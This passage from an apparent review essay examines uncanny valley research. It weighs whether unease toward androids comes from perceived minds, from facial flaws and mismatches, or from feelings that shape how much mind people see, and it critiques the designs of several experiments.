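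The first column of the table is a serious problem for that conclusion. According to the procedure description, the faces shown for 100 milliseconds were unfiltered in both conditions, so their ratings should have been about the same, but they were 0.77 points lower in the filtered condition for the first group and 0.72 lower for the second. The fall in ratings disappeared in the filtered condition largely because the ratings started low. In the first group, ratings of the unfiltered androids fell 0.81 points between the shortest and longest presentations, while ratings of the filtered ones rose 0.28, a difference of 1.09. The gap at 100 milliseconds, which the filter could not have caused, accounts for about 70% of that difference, and the share in the second group is almost the same.

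A likely explanation is that the students remembered which faces were robots. They seem to have finished the unfiltered condition before starting the filtered one, and Wang and colleagues do not mention reversing the order for half of them. If so, the students had already seen every android four times before the filtered condition began, twice for a full second. Their ratings at that point (2.69 and 2.80) were close to the ones they had given the same faces after a one-second look (2.65 in both groups).

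The same order could have reduced the unease. Students would have been seeing each android for the eighth time when they rated its uncanniness in the filtered condition, but for the fourth time in the unfiltered one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure may distort judgments of uncanniness. The remaining evidence for their account is the difference at one second, when the filtered androids looked about a third of a point more alive than the unfiltered ones and were also less uncanny. Memory doesn't readily explain why they looked more alive.

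But filtering also changes the picture itself. Blurring a face can hide a badly shaped eyelid, and removing coarse information can hide an odd arrangement of features. Either could make an android less unpleasant to look at and harder to tell from a person, even if the unease doesn't depend on whether people see a mind. Wang and colleagues considered a version of this objection, that filtering merely makes a face look less human. They replied that filtering should then have changed the uncanniness of human and mechanical faces too, but it had no significant effect on either. In the first group, human faces became slightly more uncanny, though the change fell just short of significance.

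That reply holds if the filter changes every face in the same way, but not if it hides flaws, because androids have those flaws and photographs of real people mostly don't. Androids were also the most uncanny faces to begin with, so a filter, or simple familiarity, had more unease to remove.

One of the researchers' predictions also failed. They expected removing fine detail to have the larger effect, because the closer look supposedly depends on it, but they found no significant difference between the two filters. They suggest that people may need coarse information to make sense of the details, or to see how the parts of a face fit together. That is possible, but we would also expect this result if any filter that hides part of an android makes it less eerie.

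A more direct test would compare individual androids. If people feel unease because they stop seeing a mind, the faces whose ratings fall most between the first glance and the longer look should be the most uncanny. Wang and colleagues had both kinds of rating for 25 androids, but they report only that the averages changed in the expected directions.

### When the unease begins

If the unease depends on a second look, people who get only a glimpse should feel less of it. Yam, Gong and Xu (2024), in *A stimulus exposure of 50 ms elicits the uncanny valley effect*, tested something close to this by showing 41 people faces ranging from human to robot for either 50 milliseconds or three seconds and asking them to rate how attractive, eerie and human each face was. (This is a different Yam from the one who led the hotel experiment.) The uncanny valley effect was similar at both durations. But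 a student thesis from the University of Twente, *Replicating the uncanny valley across conditions using morphed and robotic faces* (2016), found a clear valley after long viewing and not after short viewing.

People go on thinking about a face after it has left the screen, so the 50-millisecond result is less damaging to this view than it looks. Someone who sees an android that briefly can still work out a moment later that something was wrong with it, and feel uneasy by the time the question appears. The same applies to Wang and colleagues' own experiments, where the exposure times controlled how much of the face people could take in but didn't stop the second stage from running after a short glimpse.

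Brain recordings give a better idea of timing. In *Electrophysiological Correlates of the Uncanny Valley*, Yamaguchi, Bautista and Daly (2026) analyzed recordings from 32 people who viewed 50 robot faces, from mechanical to nearly human, nine times each. Participants' ratings of the faces, from creepy to pleasant, followed a clear valley. So did the N400, a brain response that tends to be larger when something violates expectations, measured between 350 and 550 milliseconds after the face appeared. An earlier response to faces, between 150 and 200 milliseconds, did not follow the valley.

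This fits the second stage in Wang and colleagues' account, but it doesn't show which expectation the faces violated. Viewers may have expected a mind and not found one, or they may have expected a normal human face or, as Gray and Wegner would argue, a machine without feelings. Yamaguchi and colleagues favor the idea that robot faces violate expectations about human faces, and they did not ask participants about minds.

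The brain may also distinguish androids from people much earlier than 400 milliseconds. *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks* describes two experiments in which a computer program learned to tell, from brain recordings alone, whether someone was looking at a human face or at an android or a realistic silicone mask. The program succeeded at about 100 milliseconds and again at about 500 to 800. The early signal might reflect simple visual differences that viewers hadn't yet noticed, but it still weakens the assumption that the brain treats an android just like a person at 100 milliseconds.

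The hypothesis also needs something more to explain why the unease lasts. In Wang and colleagues' first study, nearly all of the fall was over by 500 milliseconds, yet hotel guests in Sasebo still reported unease after dealing with a humanoid receptionist for an entire check-in. Most mistakes of this kind stop bothering people once they notice them. Someone who takes a shop mannequin for a customer might be startled, but doesn't usually stay uneasy. Perhaps a moving, talking android keeps prompting people to see a mind and then stop seeing it, though no experiment that shows photographs for half a second could demonstrate this.

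### Robots and people in the same scenes

Wang and colleagues measured changes over less than a second. A simpler question is whether people feel more uneasy about robots in which they see less mind. Quadflieg, Ul-Haq and Mavridis (2016) examined this in *Now you feel it, now you don’t*, using pictures of a robot interacting with a person in 40 different ways, such as giving directions, hugging someone or giving money to a beggar. The same type of robot appeared in every picture, so differences in its design can't explain the results. Online, 155 people from 42 countries rated the robot in each scene on several seven-point scales, including one from reassuring to eerie and one from able to unable to have emotions.

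The robot was slightly less eerie in scenes where it seemed more capable of emotion, the opposite of what Gray and Wegner's theory suggests. Each extra point of emotional capability went with a drop of 0.07 points in eeriness, and each extra point of intelligence with a drop of 0.19. When Quadflieg and colleagues also took into account how animate and human-like the robot seemed, the link with emotion disappeared, but the link with intelligence remained. People found the robot less believable when it seemed more emotional, which fits Gray and Wegner's claim that people don't expect machines to feel, but this breach of their expectations didn't make them more uneasy.

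The second study, in a laboratory in Abu Dhabi, used 20 of these scenes and 20 matching ones in which a person took the robot's place. The 106 participants found the people in the scenes eerier when those people seemed less able to have emotions. Each one-point drop in this perceived ability went with 0.2 to 0.3 points more eeriness. Participants had first written about feeling either powerful or powerless, which made little difference to this result. For robots, eeriness had no significant link with emotion. Usefulness mattered most, and each extra point of it went with about a third of a point less eeriness.

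Quadflieg and colleagues found more unease where people saw less mind, but for robots this was mainly true of intelligence. The result for people matches Gray and Wegner's experiment with the man who could not feel. The result for robots counts against the idea that seeing feeling in them makes them eerier, at least for small differences between scenes. It supports the dehumanization hypothesis only weakly, because seeing little mind is not the same as ceasing to see one. Mechanical-looking robots seem to have very little mind, yet Wang and colleagues note that people find them less uncanny than androids.

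The study was also correlational, so its ratings can't show whether seeing less mind caused the unease. A picture of a robot hugging someone may be pleasant to look at, which could make the robot seem both less eerie and more capable of emotion. Or unease about a robot may have made people less willing to credit it with a mind.

### Two ways of avoiding the unease

If people feel unease because they stop seeing a mind in a robot, designers could prevent it by making the robot look so mechanical that nobody sees a mind in it, or by making it so convincing that nobody has a reason to stop seeing one. People would be comfortable around both robots but would see far more mind in the second. We therefore couldn't tell from a drop in eeriness alone whether people now think a robot is more or less conscious.

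This also resolves an apparent contradiction over dehumanization, which reduced unease in Yam, Bigman and Gray's experiments but causes it on this view. Participants got the message before they saw the robot, so they may have attributed less mind to it from the start and had less to withdraw later.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear why people should feel bad when they stop seeing a mind in an android. They suggest that dehumanizing the android triggers disgust, which they describe as an evolved reaction that makes people avoid others they see as harmful or worthless. The brain recordings offer little support for a strong emotional response of any kind. The signals that Yamaguchi and colleagues associated with negative emotion did not follow the uncanny valley pattern, although they may have been too weak to detect.

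Some of the research that Wang and colleagues cite is about the reverse effect, in which disgust leads people to dehumanize others. If both effects occur, noticing a flaw in an android would make people see less of a mind in it, which would cause unease, and the unease would make them see even less. Reducing the unease would then partly restore their perception of a mind. If seeing less of a mind causes unease but not the reverse, reducing the unease would not change their judgment, because they would still have noticed the flaw.

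The filtering experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the filter altered the face itself. It also doesn't show that people have to stop seeing a mind in order to feel unease. Wang and colleagues consider their view compatible with theories of visual mismatch, in which the unease comes from features that don't belong together. They think such features unsettle people by making them stop seeing a mind. But the same features could make an android look less alive and also make it eerie, without either effect causing the other.

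## The view that unease comes from how the machine looks

Perceptual accounts of the uncanny valley hold that an android unsettles people because something about its appearance is wrong, and that it would equally unsettle someone who had never wondered whether it could feel. Researchers who hold this view disagree about what is wrong with the appearance.

### What could be wrong with an almost-human face

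One idea is perceptual mismatch, in which a figure combines features from different kinds of thing, such as human skin with oversized eyes, or a robot's head with a human voice. Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, describe a model by Roger Moore that puts this into a formula:

affinity = P − kT

P is how likely a person is to come across such a figure, T is the tension its mismatched features create, and k is how sensitive the person is to that tension. An ordinary human face is common and its features belong together, so affinity is high. An android with lifelike skin and mechanical eyes creates a lot of tension, which can push affinity below zero. Chattopadhyay and MacDorman later replaced P with how familiar the figure seems. Their version worked for things shaped like people or animals, but not for plants or inanimate objects.

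According to atypicality theories, a face can cause unease just by being far from the usual example of its kind, even without a clash between categories. A human face with a very long chin is one example. Diel and MacDorman propose an extended version in which the same oddity disturbs people more when the figure looks more human.

The oldest idea is category ambiguity, which goes back to a 1906 essay by Ernst Jentsch. According to this idea, people are uneasy when they can't tell whether something is a person or an object, or whether it is alive. But a skeleton can be uncanny even though everybody knows what it is, and in several experiments the eeriest pictures were not the ones people found hardest to categorize.

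The last idea concerns how people read faces. All faces have the same basic layout, so people learn to tell them apart by small differences in spacing, a skill called configural processing. This skill also makes them very good at noticing when the spacing is wrong. The Thatcher illusion, named after Margaret Thatcher, demonstrates this. A photograph of a face looks grotesque if the eyes and mouth are turned upside down. If the whole photograph is then turned upside down, the face looks almost normal, because people read an inverted face one feature at a time and miss how the parts fit together.

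These ideas overlap, and any of them could explain why an android with badly spaced glass eyes would be eerie. What matters more for the question of consciousness is that none of them requires people to think about what the android feels. Category ambiguity comes closest to requiring this, because someone unsure whether a figure is a living person is probably also unsure whether it has a mind.

### Strange cats and houses

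Diel and MacDorman tested nine classes of theory in one experiment. Besides the perceptual theories, these included the ideas that uncanny figures look diseased, look like poor mates, resemble psychopaths, or are simply new to us. The 136 participants went online and rated the eeriness of 50 grayscale pictures, five of each of ten kinds, on a scale from 0 to 100. Six kinds were ordinary human faces, cats' faces and houses, and versions of each with some parts turned upside down (the eyes and mouth, or the door and windows). The other four were faces with extremely distorted proportions, people with severe facial disfigurements, diseased body parts, and greebles, which are computer-generated figures that most people have never seen.

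| Comparison | Difference in eeriness |
|---|---|
| Human face with eyes and mouth upside down, against ordinary face | 49.1 |
| Cat's face with eyes and mouth upside down, against ordinary cat | 30.9 |
| House with door and windows upside down, against ordinary house | 13.0 |
| Distorted human face, against ordinary face | 55.1 |
| Person with a facial disfigurement, against ordinary face | 52.5 |
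| Diseased body part, against ordinary face | 41.5 |
| Greeble, against ordinary faces, cats and houses | 26.7 |

The houses are the most useful pictures here because hardly anyone thinks a house can feel. The eeriness added by upside-down windows therefore can't easily be explained by people seeing a mind in the house or ceasing to see one. But the increase was small, and the scale may have exaggerated it. Participants rated each picture from "dull" to "weird," "routine" to "eerie," and "bland" to "creepy," so a house could score higher just for being odd. Diel and MacDorman accept that people may dislike a strange house for different reasons than they dislike an android or a computer with feelings.

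Turning parts upside down had the largest effect on people, a smaller one on cats and the smallest on houses. Configural processing theories predict this order, because people have the most practice with human faces and because houses vary more in layout. But most people would also rank the three in this order by how much mind they have, so someone who thinks that unease depends on minds could expect the same result.

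Diel and MacDorman tested for nine effects. Configural processing and the extended version of atypicality each predicted eight of them, the most of any theory. Avoidance of threats such as disease predicted seven, perceptual mismatch six, and category ambiguity three, or five in a version limited to boundaries such as living and nonliving. These scores are less informative than they look because all nine effects were significant, so each score just counts the effects a theory predicted, and no theory lost a point for a wrong prediction. Diel and MacDorman also warn that the totals depend on which hypotheses and pictures they chose.

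Diel and MacDorman separately tested the ninth class of theory, that people are uneasy because they empathize with an object they know to be lifeless. If it were right, more empathetic people should have found the pictures eerier, but they didn't. This result is little evidence for or against Gray and Wegner's theory, because believing that a machine can feel isn't the same as being an empathetic person. Diel and MacDorman say they did not test theories about attributing minds. They found that a wrong arrangement of parts can be enough to make something eerie, which leaves open whether perceived minds add to the eeriness of robots.

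Diel and Lewis (2024), in *Rethinking the uncanny valley as a moderated linear function*, turned the idea about practice into a simpler alternative to Mori's curve. They propose that people find a face more uncanny the more distorted it is, and that the effect is stronger for the kinds of face they are best at reading. In the usual notation for such models, this is:

U = b₀ + b₁D + b₂S + b₃(D × S)

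U is uncanniness, D is the amount of distortion and S is how specialized people are in reading that kind of face. If b₃ is positive, each increase in distortion adds more uncanniness when S is high. Mechanical robots' faces vary so much that people don't know how far apart the eyes should be, so they don't notice flaws. An android's face looks human enough for people to use their skill with faces, and they notice its flaws. People also read real human faces closely, but usually find nothing wrong. The model therefore produces the uncanny valley without a separate rule for faces that are almost human.

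To test this, Diel and Lewis had 120 psychology students at Cardiff University memorize real faces, cartoons, drawings, computer-generated faces and robots' faces, some upright and some upside down. People recognize upside-down faces less well, and the researchers used the size of this loss to measure specialization. The students also rated faces with the eyes and mouth moved out of place by up to four steps. Distortion increased uncanniness more for the types of face in which the students were more specialized, and a model combining distortion and specialization fitted the ratings better than a curve based on human likeness.

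Real faces and drawings differ in how much mind people see in them, as well as in how well people read them. An earlier experiment that Diel and Lewis cite avoids some of this problem by training people on a category of figures they had never seen before. After training, people found distorted examples more uncanny than normal ones, and the training made the difference larger. Learning to tell unfamiliar figures apart gives people little reason to think that the figures can feel, so this is better evidence for a purely perceptual effect than the comparison of people, cats and houses. The effect may also extend to sound, since *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* describes the same account as covering distorted voices.

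### Human heads on mechanical bodies

Altered photographs can isolate a flaw, but most robots have many unusual features at once. In *Understanding the Uncanny*, Strait, Floerke and colleagues (2017) tried to separate atypical features from category ambiguity. They used photographs of 40 people and robots that seemed human but not ordinary, and of ten mechanical robots and ten ordinary people.

The atypical robots had a very human head on a mechanical body, like Albert Hubo, which has Albert Einstein's face. The ambiguous robots were androids that viewers could mistake for people. For comparison, the atypical humans had bionic limbs, and the ambiguous humans wore black contact lenses that covered the whole visible eye. The 72 participants saw all 60 pictures for up to 12 seconds each and could press a key to replace a picture with a blank screen. They also sorted each figure as robot or human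 and rated how eerie it was.

| Figures | Average eeriness | Sorted wrongly | Pictures ended early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical robots | 2.50 | 0% | 30% |
| Robots with a human head and mechanical body | 6.09 | 3% | 46% |
| Androids | 3.57 | 26% | 32% |
| Ordinary people | 1.26 | 0% | 37% |
| People with bionic limbs | 4.50 | 1% | 27% |
| People with black lenses | 6.05 | 14% | 48% |

Among the robots, ambiguity can't have been the main cause of the unease. Participants almost never mistook a human head on a mechanical body for a person, but they found these robots much eerier than the androids, which they misidentified about a quarter of the time. The androids were eerier than the mechanical robots, so ambiguity may contribute, but participants also rated the androids as more unusual.

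Participants found people with black lenses eerier than people with bionic limbs, which seems to support the ambiguity explanation. But they also rated the people with lenses as by far the most unusual-looking of the three groups (6.49, against 2.20 for people with bionic limbs and 1.22 for ordinary people). The lenses may have been disturbing just because they look strange, or because viewers had seen them on demons in films and television. Strait and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the experiment didn't separate the effect of ambiguity from that of unusual looks, as they had intended it to.

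Pressing the key was not always a sign of discomfort. Participants ended more than a third of the pictures of ordinary people early, mostly out of boredom. When they ended pictures of robots with human heads early, being unnerved was the reason they gave about half the time. Ending a picture early is a mild form of avoidance, but it is behavioral evidence that supports the ratings.

Strait and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire about negative attitudes toward robots, with items such as "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions." If people are uneasy because a machine seems to feel, we might expect those who dislike that prospect to find the robots eerier. None of the 48 correlations between attitudes and reactions was significant. But the questionnaire also covered other worries, including robots dominating society. Its overall correlation with eeriness was 0.14, and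 a study of 72 people could have missed a weak link. Strait and colleagues go too far in inferring that more experience with robots is unlikely to help, because they measured attitudes only once and gave nobody more experience.

They advise making a robot's parts match, with a mechanical head on a mechanical body or a human head on a human one. This follows from the results for robots. However, all ten atypical robots had the same basic mismatch, and other odd combinations might be less disturbing.

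Unprompted comments also suggest that the face matters most. Ratajczyk (2025), in *Perceiving Artificial Agents*, analyzed more than 220,000 YouTube comments about robots. Words such as "creepy" and "scary" became more common as robots became more human-like overall, and did not become less common again for the most human-like robots. A valley-shaped pattern appeared only for facial features such as the eyes and mouth. Viewers also saw the robots move and sometimes heard them talk, so the comments weren't only about looks.

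### When people can see the machine

Readers in Gray and Wegner's supercomputer experiment were uneasy about a machine they never saw, which is a problem for any theory about looks. In *Does mind perception explain the uncanny valley?* (2024), MacDorman reanalyzed ten experiments to examine how far that result applies to visible machines. He found that machines described as able to feel were much less eerie when participants could see them than when they only read about them.

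A likely reason is that a reader who is told only that a machine feels hunger and fear has to imagine the rest, and may imagine something alarming. A picture gives the reader much more information, and a small plastic robot may look harmless however the text describes its emotions. But the comparison is between separate experiments, which can also differ in the machines they describe and in how strongly they claim that the machines have feelings. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that the supercomputer result explains the uncanny valley, but it doesn't prove that the pictures caused the difference.

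In a new, more direct experiment, MacDorman persuaded people to see more sentience in robots, but they did not find the robots eerier. If seeing sentience in a machine were enough to make it unsettling, their unease should have increased.

This is hard to reconcile with the hotel and online experiments by Yam, Bigman and Gray, in which telling people that robots cannot feel made humanoid robots less eerie. Their message may have worked mainly by other means, since perceived experience accounted for only a small part of the reduction. Strengthening the belief that robots can feel may also have a different effect from weakening it. A person who already senses some feeling in a humanoid robot might relax on hearing that it has none, but not become more uneasy on hearing that it has a little more than they had thought.

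MacDorman allows that perceiving a mind in a machine may add to the unease its appearance has already caused. Yin, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *More than appearance*, found a pattern like this in two experiments with 80 participants each. People disliked human-looking robots more than mechanical ones, and disliked them even more when they had high mental ability. Mental ability made no difference to how much people disliked mechanical robots.

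The extra dislike appeared when the robot's thoughts mainly concerned itself, but not when it used its mental abilities to understand other people. A self-absorbed robot may simply seem less friendly, and Yin and colleagues measured likability, which they treated as the reverse of eeriness. Their results therefore fit MacDorman's qualification but do not show that a mind makes a robot creepier.

Ratajczyk varied both how a character looked and who participants thought controlled it in one virtual reality experiment. The final sample was 116 people in Poznań, Poland. Each put on a headset and sat in a virtual café opposite either a robot with a mechanical face or a realistic human character. The participant and the character played a guessing game, asking each other yes-or-no questions. Some participants believed that an AI controlled the character, and others believed that another participant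 controlled it from a different laboratory. In fact, a hidden experimenter played recorded lines in every game, including a few that expressed feelings, such as being glad to have succeeded. Participants in the AI groups had also read a fake news article about AI that could empathize with people.

The robot was eerier than the human character, but the difference was small and only just significant (p = 0.049). Appearance explained about 3% of the variation left after accounting for the other factors. Whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a person had no significant effect on eeriness, nor did the combination of appearance and controller. The human-looking AI did not stand out, although it should have if a feeling machine is especially eerie when it looks human.

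The combination of appearance and supposed mind did affect other reactions. Participants thought the character behaved more realistically when a robot body was paired with an AI or a human body with a human player. They also liked these matching characters more, apparently because the behavior seemed more realistic, although no two groups differed significantly in liking. A designer who measured only liking could mistake this increase for a weaker uncanny valley effect.

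Ratajczyk's failure to find an effect of the AI is only limited evidence that there is none. With about 58 people in each half of the comparison, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Stein and Ohler found one with even fewer participants, but their participants watched two characters talk, while Ratajczyk's had a game to concentrate on. Ratajczyk also checked whether people believed the story about who controlled the character, but not whether they thought the AI could feel. Some may have believed the character was an AI but dismissed the article's claims about empathy, and Gray and Wegner's theory would not predict more unease in those people.

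The appearance result also fits poorly with the uncanny valley, because the less human figure was eerier. Ratajczyk chose the robot partly because earlier research had found that robots with a human body and a simple face are often eerie. The robot's mouth was a red light that flickered when it spoke, and Ratajczyk suggests that participants were uneasy because they couldn't read its emotions. If so, the robot's looks caused the unease by making its inner state hard to judge.

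In an earlier experiment in the same virtual café, participants met four characters, ranging from clearly robotic to clearly human, and found a moderately human-like robot the eeriest. Those who believed more strongly that human nature is unique found that robot eerier than others did, but there was no such difference for the other characters. This suggests that what people think a human being is can affect how disturbing they find the same face, even among characters that look very different from one another. However, the finding is a correlation, and believing that humans are special is not the same as judging whether the robot can feel.

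### Redesigning a face

If looks cause the unease, designers could remove it without changing how conscious people think the robot is. Suppose an android has lifelike skin but eyes that are slightly too far apart. Moving the eyes closer together would make the face less eerie. People who thought the android couldn't feel because it was a machine would still think so, and people impressed by its conversation would have as much reason to be impressed as before.

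None of the experiments on visual features has tested whether judgements of consciousness would stay the same if people's unease changed. Diel and MacDorman, Diel and Lewis, and Strait and colleagues measured reactions to appearance but did not ask participants how much the figures could feel, and neither did Ratajczyk in the virtual café. The claim that these judgements would stay the same is an inference from evidence about what causes unease.

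There is also good reason to doubt that inference, because people may use the same features that unsettle them to judge whether something has a mind. People look at eyes and faces to work out what others are feeling. The two eeriest groups in Strait and colleagues' study had either a human head on a mechanical body or blacked-out eyes, and the researchers connect both with features that suggest a mind. Schein and Gray had already linked eyes like these to perceived minds. Ratajczyk cites research in which people thought robots without expressive faces were less capable of emotion.

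A redesign could therefore change both how uneasy people feel about a machine and how able to feel they think it is, even if neither reaction affects the other. Giving an android a plain metal face or a perfect human one might make it less eerie, but the metal face would probably make it seem less able to feel, and the human face more so. A researcher who saw only the ratings could conclude that people's greater comfort had changed how much feeling they saw in the android, when the new face had changed it directly.

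People's impressions of a machine may also differ from their beliefs about it. Expressive eyes could give people a sense that somebody is there, whatever they believe after reading an article about empathetic AI. Defenders of Gray and Wegner could say that this impression causes the unease and that the written messages used in experiments barely change it. This would explain why changing beliefs about visible robots sometimes has little effect. It would also make the theory harder to test, unless researchers can measure the impression separately from both the face that produces it and the unease it is supposed to cause.

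Researchers could partly avoid this problem by correcting flaws that have little to do with whether a robot seems to have a mind. They might give a robot a body that matches its head, keep the same eyes, expression and voice, and then ask separate groups how eerie it is and how much it can feel. If the robot seemed less eerie but people thought it could feel just as much as before, its looks would have affected their unease without affecting that judgement. If people thought the redesigned robot could feel more, the reason would be less clear, because a matching body might make it look more alive as well as more pleasant.

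## The view that feelings toward a machine shape how much mind people see in it

In the accounts so far, unease comes from a machine's looks or from a judgement about its mind. But unease could also influence that judgement, if it makes people less willing to believe that an android feels anything.

Most researchers who have studied how feelings affect perceived minds worked with feelings other than eeriness, such as tenderness, loneliness or pity. These are poor stand-ins for eeriness because someone can pity an injured rat and still find it creepy, so more pity doesn't have to mean less eeriness. Evidence that pity makes a robot seem more able to feel therefore wouldn't show that eeriness makes it seem less able.

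### The phenomenal stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of making sense of a thing. People can treat it as matter that obeys physical laws, as a device with a purpose, or as an agent with beliefs and goals. A driver who complains that the satnav "wants" to go through the city center is treating it as an agent. In 2006, Philip Robbins and Anthony Jack argued that people can also treat a thing as having experiences, which they called the phenomenal stance. The driver doesn't take this stance toward the satnav, because people don't feel sorry for a satnav when it loses its signal.

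According to Gough (2024), in *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status*, people who take the stance not only list the experiences that something has but also have a "felt appreciation" of what those experiences are like. This appreciation comes from instinctive empathy, an involuntary reaction that also affects the body. For example, people usually feel pleasure when they watch someone enjoy themselves and distress when they watch someone suffer. Robbins and Jack infer that someone who couldn't understand sadness couldn't fully regard anything else as sad. They also use brain research to argue that this capacity is separate from the one people use to attribute beliefs and goals.

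If this view is right, people's emotions toward something help produce the belief that it can feel, as well as resulting from it. Two people could then know the same facts about a robot and still disagree about whether it feels, because only one of them empathizes with it.

Eeriness might make people see less feeling in a machine by weakening their empathy for it. On this account, an unsettling face makes people want to keep their distance, which reduces their empathy and therefore how much feeling they see. Making the face less eerie would restore that empathy. This is probably the best argument that comfort affects perceived consciousness, but Robbins and Jack's theory supports only the link between empathy and perceived feeling, not the claim that eeriness weakens empathy.

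Robbins and Jack returned to the idea in a 2012 collection of papers on moral concern and consciousness. *The Moral Cognition/Consciousness Connection* (Phelan and Waytz, 2012) introduces the collection and sorts the papers partly by the direction of influence they propose. Some contributors argued that recognizing consciousness affects how people think and act morally. Others argued that moral concepts and needs lead people to see conscious states. One of them suggested that people attribute goals when they need to get something done, but experiences when they are interacting socially. Jack and Robbins argued that the influence runs in both directions.

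In two of four studies, researchers varied the description of a creature's mental abilities, and people cared more about creatures described as able to feel. In the other two, they varied how much moral concern people had, and greater concern led people to see more mind, especially more feeling. This supports the claim that caring about something affects whether people think it can feel. But people can believe it would be wrong to hurt an android and still not want to sit next to it, so moral concern can't be treated as a substitute for comfort.

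Gough goes further and argues that moral considerations help determine which beings are conscious, not just which ones people think are. In the dispute over whether fish feel pain, for example, scientists on both sides largely agree that fish avoid injury, change their behavior for a long time after being injured, and will give something up to get painkillers. The scientists disagree about how similar to humans fish must be for this to count as pain, and Gough thinks this should be decided by asking which similarities matter morally. That may describe the dispute fairly, but weighing moral reasons is different from having an emotional reaction. Gough also accepts that the phenomenal stance gives only weak support to a claim about consciousness itself.

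Wyrwa (2025), in *The bad and the good about the phenomenal stance*, objects that the theory requires ordinary people to recognize that experiences have a felt quality, although experimental research suggests that they have no such concept. Wyrwa also argues that the theory's defenders often confuse conscious states with emotions, even though some conscious states, such as seeing a color, aren't emotions. Someone who feels for a robot might therefore credit it with sadness without having any view about whether it is conscious. Wyrwa instead proposes an "affective stance", in which people who attribute emotions and moods to a being see it as something that can be wronged. That may be a better theory of moral concern, but it is mainly about how perceived feelings affect concern, not the reverse.

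Questionnaires may also miss the distinction Robbins and Jack draw between taking the full stance toward something and assigning experiences to it by rote. A person who gives a robot 3 out of 7 for pain could be doing either.

### Cuteness and disgust

In 2011, Gary Sherman and Jonathan Haidt proposed that cuteness makes people treat something as more human and disgust makes them treat it as less human. According to *The construct of cuteness*, a study of cute content on social media, they reasoned that cute things make people want to play and connect with them, even when they are objects. This would explain why toys and film characters so often have human qualities. Disgust, they argued, has the opposite effect, and in extreme cases it puts a person or object outside "the protection of the moral circle," so that people no longer think harming them is forbidden.

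This proposal is closer to the uncanny valley than the phenomenal stance is, because disgust overlaps with eeriness. Schein and Gray included "disgusting" in their measure of uncanniness. If disgust makes people see less mind, some of the unease that androids cause might have the same effect.

In *Too Cute for Words*, Steinnes, Blomster and colleagues (2019) tested part of the claim about cuteness with videos of animals. They studied *kama muta*, their name for the warm feeling of being moved, which they think people have when a bond suddenly becomes closer. In the first study, 217 people each watched a cute animal, such as a kitten or a bunny, and a less cute one, such as an anglerfish or an octopus. The cute animals moved them more. In the second study, some people saw cute animals cuddling, licking or feeding each other, while others saw cute animals that were not interacting. The affectionate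 animals moved people more and also seemed more human to them.

Steinnes and colleagues changed the animals' behavior, which could have both moved viewers and made the animals seem more human. An animal that licks its companion appears to be fond of it, so viewers had good reason to see more feeling in the affectionate animals whether or not they were moved. The study therefore doesn't show that being moved made the animals seem more human. Showing everyone the same video after changing their mood would have been a better test.

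Cute features can also affect judgements without making people feel warmth. *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers*, which covers AI avatars as well as human names and faces, lists several impressions that babyish features may give, including innocence, harmlessness and reduced agency. Big eyes might therefore make a robot seem both more lovable and less able to plan, and either impression might lead people to think it feels more.

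The evidence on disgust is mostly about how people see other people. *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* describes a finding that people who are easily disgusted dehumanize immigrants more than others do. It also describes brain scans of people looking at members of groups that often provoke disgust, such as homeless people and drug addicts. The scans showed more activity in two areas that respond during disgust, but not the usual activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which people use when thinking about other people. *Moved by Observing the Love of Others* mentions studies that link dehumanization to the disgust people feel when they read about violent or sexual crimes, Roma living in unhygienic conditions, or refugees who cheat.

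None of these findings isolates the effect of disgust. People who read about a violent crime learn something about the criminal that could cause both the disgust and the dehumanization. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* offers another possible explanation for the brain scans: many observers see homeless people as very different from themselves, and may therefore make little use of self-knowledge when judging them. To test the effect of disgust itself, researchers could expose people to an unrelated source of it, such as a foul smell, and then ask them how much an android can feel.

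Even then, disgust could make an android seem less intelligent without making it seem less able to feel pain, and the ability to feel is what matters here. According to *Moved by Observing the Love of Others*, disgusting things often remind people that humans are not very different from animals, and people who dehumanize others tend to see them as irrational, crude and savage. This kind of dehumanization likens its targets to animals, which can suffer, rather than to machines, as in Yam, Bigman and Gray's experiments.

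### Loneliness, fear and inner conflict

In an experiment published in 2008, Nicholas Epley and colleagues used film clips to make some people feel lonely and others afraid, then asked them about pets and supernatural beings. The clips changed people's feelings but nothing about what they were judging. People who watched the lonely clip were more likely to describe a pet in words that suit a companion, such as "thoughtful" or "considerate," and believed more strongly in supernatural beings. Fear did not have the same effect.

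The film clips gave people no new information about pets or gods, so their effect is better evidence than the animal videos that a feeling can change how much mind people see. But it gives little reason to expect eeriness to do the same. Epley and colleagues think lonely people look for human qualities in animals, gadgets and gods to make up for missing company, and an unsettling android does not create that need. Fear is closer to eeriness, which Mori guessed was an instinct that protects people from danger. The result for fear suggests that unpleasant feelings don't all affect perceived minds in the same way.

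In *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, Baker, Li and colleagues (2024) define cognitive dissonance as awareness of a conflict between ideas, or between an idea and an experience, which often comes with some discomfort. They expected people who felt such a conflict to think again about a robot and see more mind in it.

Thinking again should raise or lower how much mind people see in a machine depending on their first impression. Epley and colleagues have argued that people first treat a machine as human-like and then correct themselves, so more thought should reduce the mind they see. Baker and colleagues think that people sometimes start with a sharp distinction between humans and machines and relax it later. They cite earlier research in which people who answered quickly distinguished more sharply between the two than people who took longer.

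Baker and colleagues tried to create dissonance by asking 122 people in the United States to write five to eight sentences on either why someone might believe in God or why someone might not. Most Americans believe in God, so the researchers expected more inner conflict among those who argued against belief. Everyone then watched a 34-second video in which a woman finds a door locked, looks for her keys, hears a noise and turns to see a small robot holding them. The robot moves away and she follows. Participants rated whether the robot had intentions, free will, consciousness, emotions and a mind of its own, and later answered six questions about dissonance.

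The essays did not create the intended discomfort. Dissonance averaged only 2.02 on a scale from 1 to 7 and was about the same whichever side people argued (p = 0.86). People who reported more dissonance also saw more mind in the robot (standardized coefficient 0.29, 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.46), but the experiment can't show what inducing discomfort does, because the essay task didn't make one group more uncomfortable than the other. The essays did affect the ratings in some other way, since people who argued for belief rated the robot's mind at 2.72 and those who argued against it rated it at 2.18.

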